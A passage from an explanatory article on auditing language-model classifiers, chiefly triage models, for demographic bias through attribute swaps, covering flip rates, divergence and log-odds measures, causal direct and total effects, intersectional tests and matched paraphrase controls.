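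They ran the pairs through five models at temperature zero under four conditions: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, an instruction to ignore demographics, and the plain instruction with name, age and sex removed from the text. This produced 374,275 usable answers. They recorded the assigned level rather than a class distribution, so their main result is a *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the level changed. The second number in each cell below is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

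| Model | Plain | Step by step | Ignore demographics | Identifiers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%, 1.34 | 11.6%, 1.00 | 11.7%, 1.10 | 0.5%, 1.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%, 0.92 | 63.9%, 0.90 | 48.9%, 0.96 | 63.5%, 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, 2.15 | 57.5%, 1.35 | 11.3%, 2.12 | 11.9%, 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%, 0.92 | 46.9%, 1.04 | 34.3%, 1.05 | 13.5%, 0.93 |
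| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%, 1.11 | 46.9%, 0.86 | 38.1%, 0.80 | 4.8%, 0.99 |

The flip rates alone are no evidence that DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron is sensitive to gender. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive, because every flip rate under the plain instruction exceeded 5%, the limit they had set in advance for random variation. But the last column gives the flip rates with name, age and sex removed. The two texts of a pair are then identical, so any flips must come from variation between runs. DeepSeek flipped on 11.9% of identical pairs and 12.0% of swapped ones, Mistral's two rates are similarly close, and Nemotron flipped more often on identical texts. Gemini's flip rate is strong evidence of sensitivity to gender (11.7% on swapped pairs against 0.5% on identical ones), while about half of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips could be noise.

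The direction of the flips is more informative, since random variation should disadvantage men and women equally often. DeepSeek's flips disadvantaged the woman more than twice as often as the man (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 1.90 to 2.44). In chest-pain cases, 91 flips disadvantaged the woman and 10 the man. Gemini's flips also disadvantaged the woman more often, with a ratio of 4.83 for chest pain. Its overall ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. DeepSeek's ratio was highest for Hispanic patients (2.79) and lowest for Black patients (1.92).

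Group averages would not have shown any of this. Under the plain instruction, the shares of women and men that each model put in level 1 or 2 differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. Women and men whom DeepSeek assigned to the same level were also admitted to hospital at nearly equal rates.

Neither changed instruction was a reliable remedy. Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the nurses' levels in all five models. Gemini had matched the nurses most often under the plain instruction (44.3% of cases), but with step-by-step reasoning it put 93% of patients in level 1, so its steady flip rate means little. Telling models to ignore demographics brought Gemini's ratio closer to one but roughly tripled Mistral's flip rate and almost quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's. We can't tell how much of those increases is noise, because Young and Matthews did not run identical texts under that instruction.

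Changing name and sex together keeps the text natural but does not show which one affected the model. Young and Matthews therefore also tried smaller edits on Gemini and DeepSeek. They changed only the sex ("Keisha, 59-year-old male"), changed only the name within the same sex and race (Keisha to Aaliyah), or removed both but kept the age.

| Edit | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
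| Name and sex | 11.7%, 1.34 | 12.0%, 2.15 |
| Sex only | 19.2%, 1.00 | 11.0%, 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5%, 0.82 | 9.9%, 1.02 |
| Both removed, age kept | 18.0%, 0.95 | 12.9%, 1.25 |

In DeepSeek, the word for the patient's sex was enough to produce a clear lean against women, and a matching name seems to have strengthened it. In Gemini, the flip rate was higher for the smaller edits than for the full swap. A change of provider is a more likely explanation than the interaction between name and gender proposed in *EQUITRIAGE*. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's smaller edits through a different provider from the one they had used for the originals, apparently without rerunning the originals there. All three edits then gave a flip rate of 18–19%, as would be expected if the change of provider caused most of the flips.

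The last row is also hard to interpret, because it compares an original that states the patient's sex with an edited text that does not. DeepSeek's remaining lean of 1.25 may be the effect of that stated sex. Young and Matthews infer that the lean comes from age, but both versions of a patient have the same age, so age alone cannot distinguish the man from the woman.

### Choosing the reference value

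When an analyst changes "White" to "Black", "White" may not be a neutral starting point. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled templates such as "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage" with six racial groups and had language models classify the sentiment. On this set of templates, most of the fine-tuned models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often for White people than for the average group. All of the fine-tuned models were less likely to misread negative or neutral sentences as positive when the sentences were about White people. Two other sets of templates gave similar but often weaker results, and so did prompted models.

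Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the results reflect *markedness*, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default, rather than prejudice against White people. English writers often say "president" for a White president and "Black president" for a Black one, so "White president" is unusual text, and models may handle it badly. Words for men and heterosexual people, two other assumed defaults, produced similar distortions. The explanation fits the results but remains a conjecture, because a proper test would require training a model from scratch on text that states race consistently.

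An audit that only swaps one stated race for another can miss the effect of mentioning race at all, because similar shifts in the two versions cancel. Suppose a triage model gives level 2 a probability of 0.52 when the note doesn't mention race, 0.46 when it includes "White" and 0.45 when it includes "Black". Swapping "White" for "Black" shifts the probability by only −0.01, although mentioning either race lowers it by at least 0.06. If nurses mention race mainly for Black patients, that reduction falls almost entirely on them. The analyst should therefore also run a version with no race stated and report both comparisons. Notes without a stated race describe a mixture of people, so this version can't stand in for White patients.

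Changing the patient's sex is probably less of a problem in triage notes, which routinely state it for both men and women. In other text, the same difficulty can affect any swap between a minority label and its opposite. Fryer and colleagues point out that people write "athletes" and "transgender athletes", so a comment about "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind.

### Direct and total effects

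What to hold fixed is partly a causal question. Suppose a classifier reads CVs and estimates the probability that an applicant deserves an interview. Gender can affect the estimate directly, through the words that reveal it, or indirectly, through work experience, if women more often take time out to look after children.

Write f(g, m) for the classifier's probability given gender g and m years of experience. Take a woman with six years of experience who would have had eight if she had been a man, and suppose that

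f(woman, 6) = 0.50, f(man, 6) = 0.54, f(man, 8) = 0.66.

If the analyst changes only her gender, the probability rises by 0.04, which is the *direct effect*. If the analyst also changes her experience to what it would have been had her gender been different, the probability rises by 0.16, which is the *total effect*. The difference of 0.12 is the part of the total effect due to the change in her experience.

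For a population, let M_g be the experience that a person would have with gender g. Then

total effect = E[ f(man, M_man) ] − E[ f(woman, M_woman) ],

natural direct effect = E[ f(man, M_woman) − f(woman, M_woman) ].

In the natural direct effect, each person keeps the experience they would have had as a woman. The analyst can instead give everyone the same number of years m and compute f(man, m) − f(woman, m), the *controlled direct effect*. This effect can vary with m. For example, a classifier might favour men among applicants with two years of experience but treat men and women with fifteen years alike.

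The direct effect shows whether two people with the same CV get the same result. The total effect also includes inequalities that arose before anyone wrote the CV, and it is the effect relevant to counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. Estimating it requires specifying how many years of experience the woman would have had. Toker and colleagues can do this for their benchmark because they generate its CVs from their own causal model, which they do not claim describes the real world. Most audits, including *EQUITRIAGE*, try to estimate a direct effect.

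Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a case in which the two effects differ. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared when applicants were compared within departments, because women had applied more often to the competitive ones. Judea Pearl treats the direct effect of sex, with department held fixed, as the measure of intentional discrimination.

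### Can anyone swap race or sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the causal model behind such calculations. The model assumes *modularity*, meaning that one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. An analyst can compute a direct effect of sex only if sex exists apart from department choice and one can be changed without changing the other. They argue that much of what sex supposedly causes is part of what sex is, as a social status. On this view, the expectation that women will study certain subjects is part of what being a woman means in a given society. If we hold all such things fixed and change only "sex", we change a bodily feature and lose the social category that makes discrimination a distinctive wrong.

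They see the same mistake in most interpretations of audit studies. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports a related criticism, that we must define a social category before we can imagine someone in a different one, and that no agreed definition exists.

An attribute swap changes a text, not the person it describes. Replacing "man" with "woman" in a note produces a well-defined probability shift, however one defines sex. Garg and colleagues, who tested toxicity classifiers this way, claimed no more than that. The results of Tonneau and colleagues also fit this limited reading, since they conclude that models respond to linguistic signals and not to stable demographic categories.

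With this reply, the measurement remains valid, but only as a measurement of the effect of words. If replacing "man" with "woman" lowers the probability of level 2 by 0.09, that is the effect of those words in that note. Calling it the effect of the patient's sex requires a further argument that the words represent sex as it appears in real records. The analyst must also decide which words belong to the attribute. An analyst who changes a speaker's race but keeps the dialect treats dialect as separate from race, which is the kind of assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question.

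Changing one attribute in an input can also change what the unchanged words imply. A two-year gap on a CV may suggest childcare if the applicant is a woman and unemployment if he is a man, so a classifier that responds differently to the two CVs may be reacting to that difference. Whether this is discrimination is a moral question that can't be answered by measuring the probability shift.

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) propose keeping the person's protected attribute fixed instead of swapping it, and asking what else would have had to be different for the outcome to change. This is called a *backtracking counterfactual* because it traces a different outcome back to different starting conditions.

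Their main example is an employer who offers a job to every majority applicant, but only to minority applicants whose qualification score is above a threshold. Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0. The average score among people with offers is then 0 in the majority group and about 0.80 in the minority group. This gap reveals the discrimination without anyone having to imagine a minority applicant as a member of the majority.

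Formally, let U be the actual background conditions and U* the alternative ones. The analyst specifies P_B(U* | U), which determines which alternatives count and how much weight each gets. For example, an applicant's effort might vary but not their age. Together with P(U), this gives a joint distribution over actual and alternative conditions. Let S be the changeable features that represent a person's opportunities, Ŷ the prediction, X the person's other features and A the protected attribute, with stars for counterfactual values. One of the criteria that Bynum and colleagues define is

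P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*).

The left side describes what this person would need for outcome y*, and the right side describes what people in general would need. The calculation does not require modularity, because it varies only the starting conditions and leaves every causal mechanism unchanged.

In triage, an analyst could keep "woman" in the note, vary the symptoms, and check whether women need worse symptoms than men to reach level 2. This resembles Wachter and colleagues' search for the nearest input with a different outcome, except that the protected attribute is held fixed. It is a useful supplement, but it still requires a causal model of how cases arise, and a classifier can fail the criterion even if it does not treat the groups differently. In simulated hiring data where one qualification depended on applicants' age group, even a random predictor failed.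 Swapping the word "woman" is a more direct test of whether a classifier responds to it.

### Checking the finished pairs

Whatever the method, the analyst should check the pairs before looking at any results, when there is no temptation to discard inconvenient ones. A program can list every word that differs between the two versions. For template pairs like those in *EQUITRIAGE*, the list should contain only the name and the sex. For notes that a language model has rewritten, it will expose extra edits, such as an altered time or a missing "not". (Even a flawless pair does not reveal how the classifier reacts to harmless rewording, which calls for separate paraphrase controls.)

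The opposite fault is leaving in a reference to the old value. Guerra-Adames and colleagues searched their notes for terms such as pregnancy, prostate and menstruation and excluded any that matched, along with several categories of complaint. Such searches also need to cover the medication list, because a contraceptive pill would look strange in a man's record.

Human reviewers can catch what a search misses. The raters in Fryer and colleagues' study answered four questions about each pair of texts: whether the new text was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the attribute, whether it deserved the same label as the original, and how close it was in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4. The question about the label matters most in a safety-critical setting, and in triage a clinician has to answer it. Reviewers should also see several candidate rewrites per text, because when Fryer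 and colleagues looked again at 200 texts whose top-ranked rewrite had failed, they found a plausible one further down the list for 105 of them.

Reviewers should check the original text as well as the edit. *EQUITRIAGE* prints an example pair with a blood pressure of 211/10, almost certainly a recording error. The error is the same in both versions, but a model may respond to a swap differently in a note with such an error than in an ordinary one. Analysts should record how many pairs they dropped and why, because the results apply only to the kinds of case that remain.

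## Measuring the size and direction of the shift

After checking and running the pairs, the analyst has two class distributions for each. To compare hundreds of pairs, they must reduce each pair of distributions to one or two numbers, which always loses information.

Suppose a classifier sorts patients as "emergency", "urgent" or "routine". An invented note describes a man with severe abdominal pain who lives in a rented flat. In the edited version, he lives in a homeless shelter.

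| Class | Flat | Shelter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Urgent | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| Routine | 0.08 | 0.12 | +0.04 |

### The measures on one case

Over n pairs, the flip rate is

FR = (1/n) Σ 1[top class of xᵢ ≠ top class of xᵢ′].

This pair adds nothing to it, because "emergency" is the top class in both versions. That would be true even if the shelter note had produced a much larger shift, to (0.39, 0.38, 0.23).

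The *per-class differences* in the last column make up the probability shift. With p for the distribution before the edit and q for the distribution after it,

Δ_k = q_k − p_k.

The shift Δ_k is the only measure here that shows both which classes lost probability and which gained it. But it gives one number per class, and opposite shifts cancel in an average, so the analyst should also report the average of |Δ_k|.

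*Total variation distance* combines the differences into one number:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k| = ½ (0.12 + 0.08 + 0.04) = 0.12.

The factor of ½ is there because the sum counts the shifted probability twice, once in the classes that lose it and once in the classes that gain it. If the model samples its answers, 0.12 is also the smallest share of runs in which the two notes can receive different classes, however the analyst shares random draws between them. Total variation does not show the direction of the shift, so it would still be 0.12 if the two columns of the table were swapped.

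*Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k) = 0.133 − 0.071 − 0.032 = 0.030 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Because the formula uses ratios, a change in a rare class can greatly affect the result. The measure is also asymmetric, and starting from the shelter note gives 0.031. It is infinite if a class that had some probability before the edit has none after it, which can easily happen when the analyst estimates probabilities from 30 sampled answers and none of them is "routine".

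*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (0.56, 0.34, 0.10):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) = 0.011 bits.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If someone chose one of the two notes by coin toss, seeing only the class that the model sampled would provide 0.011 bits of information about which note it was. Both divergences grow roughly with the square of the shift, so halving every difference in the table reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.030 to 0.008. A small divergence can therefore correspond to a shift that a doctor would care about.

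None of these three distances can be negative, so random noise does not average out to zero. For a two-class model with probabilities near 0.5 and 30 sampled answers per version, the measured total variation between two identical notes would average about 0.10. Analysts who have to sample should use a signed measure or subtract the value they get from identical notes.

The *log-odds change* is signed and concerns one class:

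ln(q_k / (1 − q_k)) − ln(p_k / (1 − p_k)).

For "emergency", the change in log-odds is ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.62/0.38) = −0.49, so the edit multiplied the odds of "emergency" by 0.61. If another patient's probability of "emergency" started at 0.99, the same fall in log-odds would lower it only to 0.984, a change of about 0.006. The log-odds change can therefore show an influence that barely alters a confident model's probabilities. But it does not show how much probability moved, or whether the lost probability went to "urgent" or to "routine".

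For most audits, the per-class differences and the log-odds change are a good pair to report. The per-class differences show how the classifier's probabilities for a single patient changed, and the log-odds change allows comparison between patients whose initial probabilities differed.

### Giving flips a direction

Many audits record only the assigned class, so they can't use most of these measures. They can still separate harmful flips from harmless ones. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* added one phrase of context at a time to children's triage notes and computed the change in the assigned ESI level,

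ΔESI = level with the phrase − level without it.

A positive change means that the child would wait longer. Two of the models changed their answer about equally often:

| Model | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent | Mean ΔESI | Mean absolute ΔESI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 41.2% | 31.9% | 9.3% | +0.54 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.8% | 20.3% | 20.4% | −0.01 | 0.68 |

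MedGemma mostly moved children down the queue, whereas GPT-OSS moved them up and down equally often. GPT-OSS's mean signed change is therefore close to zero, even though it responded to the added phrases. When an answer changed, it moved by an average of about 2.1 levels for MedGemma and 1.7 for GPT-OSS (the mean absolute change divided by the share of answers that changed).

The direction can also differ between two values of the same attribute. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 18.8% of cases when the phrase described stable housing, nearly always to a less urgent level, and in 18.2% of cases when the phrase described homelessness, mostly to a more urgent level. Flip rates alone would have shown almost no difference between the two phrases.

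The ratio that *EQUITRIAGE* uses for direction doesn't show how many flips there were, since two flips against women and one against men give the same ratio as 200 and 100. Subtracting the rate of flips against men from the rate against women is often more useful. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the flip rate of 12.0% and the ratio of 2.15 imply that 8.2% of pairs flipped against the woman and 3.8% against the man, a net 4.4 percentage points against women. Nemotron-3-Super had a flip rate of 43.8%, but its ratio of 0.92 gives a net 1.8 points against men.

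For a decision with two outcomes, such as calling the resuscitation team or not, the analyst can compute a rate for each direction. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use

positive switch rate = (switches from no to yes) / (cases that were no),

negative switch rate = (switches from yes to no) / (cases that were yes).

The negative and positive switch rates have different denominators, so comparing them does not show whether an edit reduces calls overall. Suppose the model calls the team for 200 of 1,000 patients, and an edit cancels ten of those calls and adds ten others. The negative switch rate is 5% (10 of 200) and the positive rate is 1.25% (10 of 800), although the total number of calls has not changed. The higher negative rate means that the edit was more likely to change the decision for a patient who had a call than for one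 who did not.

### A shift that flips almost nothing

The flip rate can barely register a real bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 4,472 short professional biographies, half of professors and half of nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had and recorded the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". Then they swapped every gendered word and compared the resulting shift in log-odds with the shift from a paraphrase of the original that changed about as many tokens.

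To estimate the direction, they fitted

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds of the paraphrase, and εᵢ is the part that gender does not explain. The indicator dᵢ is +1 when the swap makes the person a woman and −1 when it makes the person a man. With equal numbers of each, β is the average change towards "professor" when a text becomes female, after reversing the sign for texts that become male. This cancels any change that editing causes in both directions. If texts that became female moved by −0.6 and texts that became male by +0.4, β would be −0.5, and the common drift of −0.1 would drop out. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found just such a drift in their rewritten triage notes.

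For Qwen3-32B, β was −0.49, so making a biography female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.61, similar to the shelter's effect on "emergency" in the triage case. But the swap flipped only 0.7% more answers than the paraphrase did, because the model was extremely confident about most biographies. Its log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero, a change of 0.5 would flip the answer for only about 1% of texts.

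The model clearly associates women with nursing, but most biographies contain so much evidence about the person's job that the association doesn't change the classification. It could matter much more in short or ambiguous texts. Readers who saw only the flip rate might therefore miss the gender bias, while those who saw only β might expect the model to misclassify many female professors.

A flip rate also needs more data than the Jensen-Shannon divergence to detect a shift. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B flipped 0.3% more answers after the gender swap than after the paraphrase, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). On the same texts, the divergence was clearly higher after the swap (p ≈ 0.00002).

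### Which measures detect an effect

In a real audit, nobody knows the true effect, so when a measure detects no effect, there may be none or the measure may have missed it. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with effects of known size. They started from the log-odds that two Llama 3.1 models gave for 100 clinical notes on three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They added random noise to each value to imitate harmless rewording, and noise of the same size plus a further random shift to imitate an attribute swap. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of noise and effect size and counted how often each measure detected the extra shift.

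The two divergences detected effects far more reliably than the flip rate did. On the clinic question with the 8-billion-parameter model, they detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate's detection rate stayed near 5%, the false-alarm rate that the test allows. Mutual information and the phi coefficient, which measure how well the paired answers agree, did no better than the flip rate. These two measures failed completely on a question to which the model had answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 notes, because the answers barely varied. When there was no extra shift, the tests raised a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, so frequent false alarms do not explain the divergences' higher detection rate.

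The gap between the divergences and the flip rate is probably smaller in many real audits. The simulation calculated the divergences from exact probabilities, but it calculated the flip rate from answers drawn at random from those probabilities. A hospital that always uses the most probable class avoids that source of noise. The simulated shifts also had no preferred direction. When a swap moves most patients the same way, the average log-odds change may well be more powerful than either divergence, but the simulation did not test this. The results still strongly support using probabilities when the model provides them.

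### Ordered classes and unequal errors

Triage classes have an order, which total variation and the two divergences ignore. We number the classes 1 for "emergency", 2 for "urgent" and 3 for "routine", so the *expected level* is Σ k p_k, or 1.46 for the original note about the man with abdominal pain. We then consider three possible results of an edit to that note.

| After the edit | TV | KL (nats) | JSD (bits) | Log-odds of "emergency" | Expected level |
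| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.50, 0.38, 0.12) | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.011 | −0.49 | +0.16 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.024 | −0.49 | +0.24 |
| (0.74, 0.22, 0.04) | 0.12 | 0.039 | 0.013 | +0.56 | −0.16 |

Total variation is the same in every row, and none of the edits causes a flip. Yet the edit that gives (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) moves probability from "emergency" straight to "routine", and the one that gives (0.74, 0.22, 0.04) makes the patient look more urgent. The change in expected level is different for each of the three edits, but it treats the steps from "emergency" to "urgent" and from "urgent" to "routine" as equal, and few doctors would agree.

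Errors in opposite directions also have different costs. Under-triage, or ranking a patient too low, can delay treatment for a heart attack or a burst appendix. Over-triage uses up a bed and a doctor's time, which can harm other patients but usually does less damage. An analyst can include this by asking clinicians for the cost w_k of placing this patient in class k, and computing

cost shift = Σ_k w_k Δ_k.

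Suppose the clinicians agree that the man needs emergency care and set the costs at 0 for "emergency", 1 for "urgent" and 5 for "routine". The cost shift is then +0.28 for (0.50, 0.38, 0.12), +0.60 for (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and −0.28 for (0.74, 0.22, 0.04). The result depends on which class is correct, so if he needed only urgent care, part of the drop in the probability of "emergency" would be an improvement.

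The cost shift is the change in expected cost if the model samples its answer. If the hospital always uses the top class, the edit does this patient no harm, and the cost shift measures only how far his scores moved towards a harmful error.

### Reading the shift against the threshold

A hospital might call the resuscitation team whenever the probability of "emergency" reaches some threshold τ, rather than acting on the top class. If τ is 0.55, moving the man from the flat to the shelter means the hospital doesn't call the team, even though "emergency" remains the top class. If τ is 0.20, the hospital calls the team in both cases.

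Unequal costs are a good reason to set a low threshold. If a missed emergency costs c_miss and an unnecessary call costs c_call, the expected costs are p·c_miss without a call and (1 − p)·c_call with one. Calling is cheaper when

p > c_call / (c_call + c_miss).

If a missed emergency is four times as costly, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. (This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated.) Lowering the threshold changes which patients a shift can harm. A fall of δ in log-odds takes a patient below τ if

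logit(τ) ≤ logit(p) < logit(τ) + δ,

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. With δ = 0.49 and τ = 0.20, the patients at risk are those whose probability of "emergency" starts between 0.20 and 0.29. With τ = 0.50, they are those between 0.50 and 0.62. The same influence on the model could therefore cancel many calls in one hospital and hardly any in another, depending on how many patients fall within that band.

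In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that each of two patients should get priority for treatment. Patient B's chance of successful treatment was slightly lower than patient A's. They then added a sentence stating that B was a primary caregiver and A had no dependents, and asked again. DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities moved furthest towards B, but B overtook A in only 19% of its runs, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. In some conditions, DeepSeek had started with a much lower probability for B, so even a large shift left it below 0.5.

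These figures come from models revising an answer they can see. When GPT-5-mini received the extra sentence in a fresh conversation, its rate of recommending the caregiver rose by about 3 percentage points instead of 81. An analyst should therefore run the two versions the way the real system will, which in triage usually means in separate conversations.

Gibson and colleagues chose the average probability shift as their main outcome partly because it needs fewer runs than a flip rate. From a ten-run pilot with GPT-5-mini, they calculated that 20 runs per condition would estimate the shift to within about 0.014 for the attributes that mattered most. The same number of runs would estimate a flip rate near one half only to within about 0.20. But the average shift doesn't measure how many people would receive a different decision. To estimate that, the analyst has to count flips at the threshold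 the hospital uses, in a sample with the hospital's usual mix of patients.

### Two attributes at once

A model might treat homeless women worse than the separate effects of homelessness and sex would suggest. Measuring this requires four versions of the same note. The table extends the triage example with invented probabilities of "emergency" and their log-odds.

| | Flat | Shelter |
| --- | --- | --- |
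| Man | 0.62 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.00) |
| Woman | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.30 (−0.85) |

Write L for the log-odds. The *interaction contrast* is the effect of the shelter on the woman minus its effect on the man:

I = [L(woman, shelter) − L(woman, flat)] − [L(man, shelter) − L(man, flat)]

= (−0.85 − 0.20) − (0.00 − 0.49) = −0.56.

If the two effects had added up, the woman in the shelter would have had log-odds of −0.29, or a probability of 0.43. The model's probability was 0.30, so the combination lowered her log-odds by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

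An interaction can exist on one scale but not on another. Suppose another patient's four probabilities are 0.95 for the man in the flat, 0.90 after changing either attribute and 0.81 after changing both. The interaction contrast is zero in log-odds, but in probabilities it is 0.81 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.95 = −0.04. Log-odds are better for testing whether the model combines the attributes in some special way, because they remove the compression of probabilities near 0 and 1, but probabilities are better for measuring how much worse off the patient is. An analyst who reports only one scale should explain why.

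Estimating an interaction also takes more data, because the contrast includes the error of four estimates instead of two. When sampled answers have probabilities near 0.5, reducing the standard error of the probability contrast to 0.02 takes 2,500 runs per version, or 10,000 runs for one patient. In practice, analysts have to average over many notes.

Many audits use a simpler test, which reports an intersectional bias when a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. The woman in the shelter meets this condition at 0.30, but she would also have met it at 0.43, the value with no interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the simpler test misleads. In its example, a model rates a Hindu woman three points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man four points higher on depression. If these effects only add, a Muslim woman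 is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man, further than either attribute alone would put her. The paper proves that when two effects are equally large, a purely additive combination counts as intersectional bias under the simpler test whenever the angle between the effects is less than 120°.

They then built 150 synthetic datasets that contained effects of single attributes but no interactions. The simpler test, which judges significance in the usual way by shuffling the identity labels, falsely flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset. Their own method, ADDIS, fits a regression in which each attribute has its own effect, then measures how far a subgroup's average answers are from the prediction. It judges significance by keeping the fitted effects and randomly reversing the signs of the residuals. ADDIS falsely flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset. When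 they added interactions of known size, ADDIS found 84% of them, while the simpler test found 32%, even after they had corrected its significance test.

Rounding caused problems for every method. Suppose a hidden score of 2.2 rounds to 2, the cut-off for 3 is 2.5, and each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone leaves the answer at 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The rounded answers therefore show an interaction that is absent from the hidden score. With rounded answers, ADDIS raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, even when the researchers did not count false alarms in the subgroups that rounding had affected most. An audit that records only triage levels can also show false interactions, so an analyst who finds an interaction in the levels should check whether it also appears in the log-odds.

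Rahul and colleagues also asked 13 open models to rate the personality and mental health of 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, ADDIS flagged 3.0% of the subgroups and the simpler test flagged 7.1%, with little overlap. The strongest interactions combined gender identity with sexual orientation, but most were small. For example, a typical model rated the anxiety of queer transgender people 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than predicted from the separate labels. In most models, this effect weakened or disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts.

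The subgroups that combined caste and class were often too small to test this way, so the researchers used sets of four descriptions that differed only in two labels, like the four versions of the triage note. In 12 of the 13 models, changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced a larger interaction than a comparison pair of minor changes in age and class. An auditor who suspects a particular combination should write the four versions and test it directly, since a broad search may have too few cases to find it.

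## Testing whether the attribute caused the shift

Every attribute swap also changes a text's wording, and language models often respond to wording changes that should make no difference. A shift may therefore come from this general sensitivity and have little to do with the attribute.

Yang and colleagues, who ran the biography experiment, tested this on 919 case descriptions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, keeping only diagnosis questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped every gendered word, and 14.1% when they left gender alone and paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence. The difference is about seven cases and could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase test, an auditor might have attributed all the changes in the gender-swap test to gender.

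A 70-billion-parameter model was steadier, but its result was less clear. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038), and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was also higher after the swap (p = 0.016). Gender probably caused some of these changes, but the swap changed only about 13 more answers than the paraphrase did, and neither difference would remain significant after correction for the four tests in this experiment.

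### One attribute, many wordings

If the analyst changed one word and read the probabilities directly, the edit certainly caused the shift, but it is unclear which property of the edit was responsible. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the patient's sex, but also how common the word is in medical text and how well it fits the words around it. Using "female", "lady" or "F" instead might each have produced a different shift.

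Epidemiologists have the same problem with treatments that come in several versions. The health effect of losing ten kilos depends on whether a person loses them through exercise, surgery or illness, so "the effect of weight loss" has no single value. Researchers can ignore the versions only if all of them have the same effect, an assumption called *treatment variation irrelevance*. Yang and colleagues argue that attribute swaps violate it, because an attribute can enter a prompt only through some particular wording.

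Causal inference offers three remedies when versions of a treatment differ in effect. Researchers can define the treatment narrowly enough to remove those differences, show that the effect is stable across many versions, or estimate an average effect over the versions. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) includes a stability check. A model rated 5,280 texts on scales from 0 to 3, then rated them again with a reworded scoring prompt. The average ratings moved by between 0.04 and 0.27, but all four differences between demographic versions kept their direction. An auditor of a triage model can run a similar check by paraphrasing each note in several ways, making the swap in every paraphrase, and seeing whether the shift persists.

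Yang and colleagues instead estimate an average effect and compare it with the effect of rewording alone. Their reasoning is easier to follow with some notation. For note i, let the swap change the log-odds of a class by

sᵢ = aᵢ + wᵢ,

where aᵢ is the part due to the attribute and wᵢ the part due to incidental features of the wording. The analyst observes only the sum. A *control edit*, which changes the wording in a way that should not matter, produces a shift vᵢ that indicates how large wᵢ might be.

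### The procedure with matched control edits

The analyst first measures the share of the note's tokens that the swap changes. A language model then paraphrases the original note, changing about the same share of tokens but leaving the attribute as it was. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, with a tolerance of half a percentage point and up to 50 attempts per note. If no attempt was close enough, they used the closest one that did not exceed the target. In one of their examples, a patient who gives her age and sex as "28F" describes a "somewhat intense" ache after sneezing. Changing "28F" to "28M" alters one of 58 tokens, and so does the control paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

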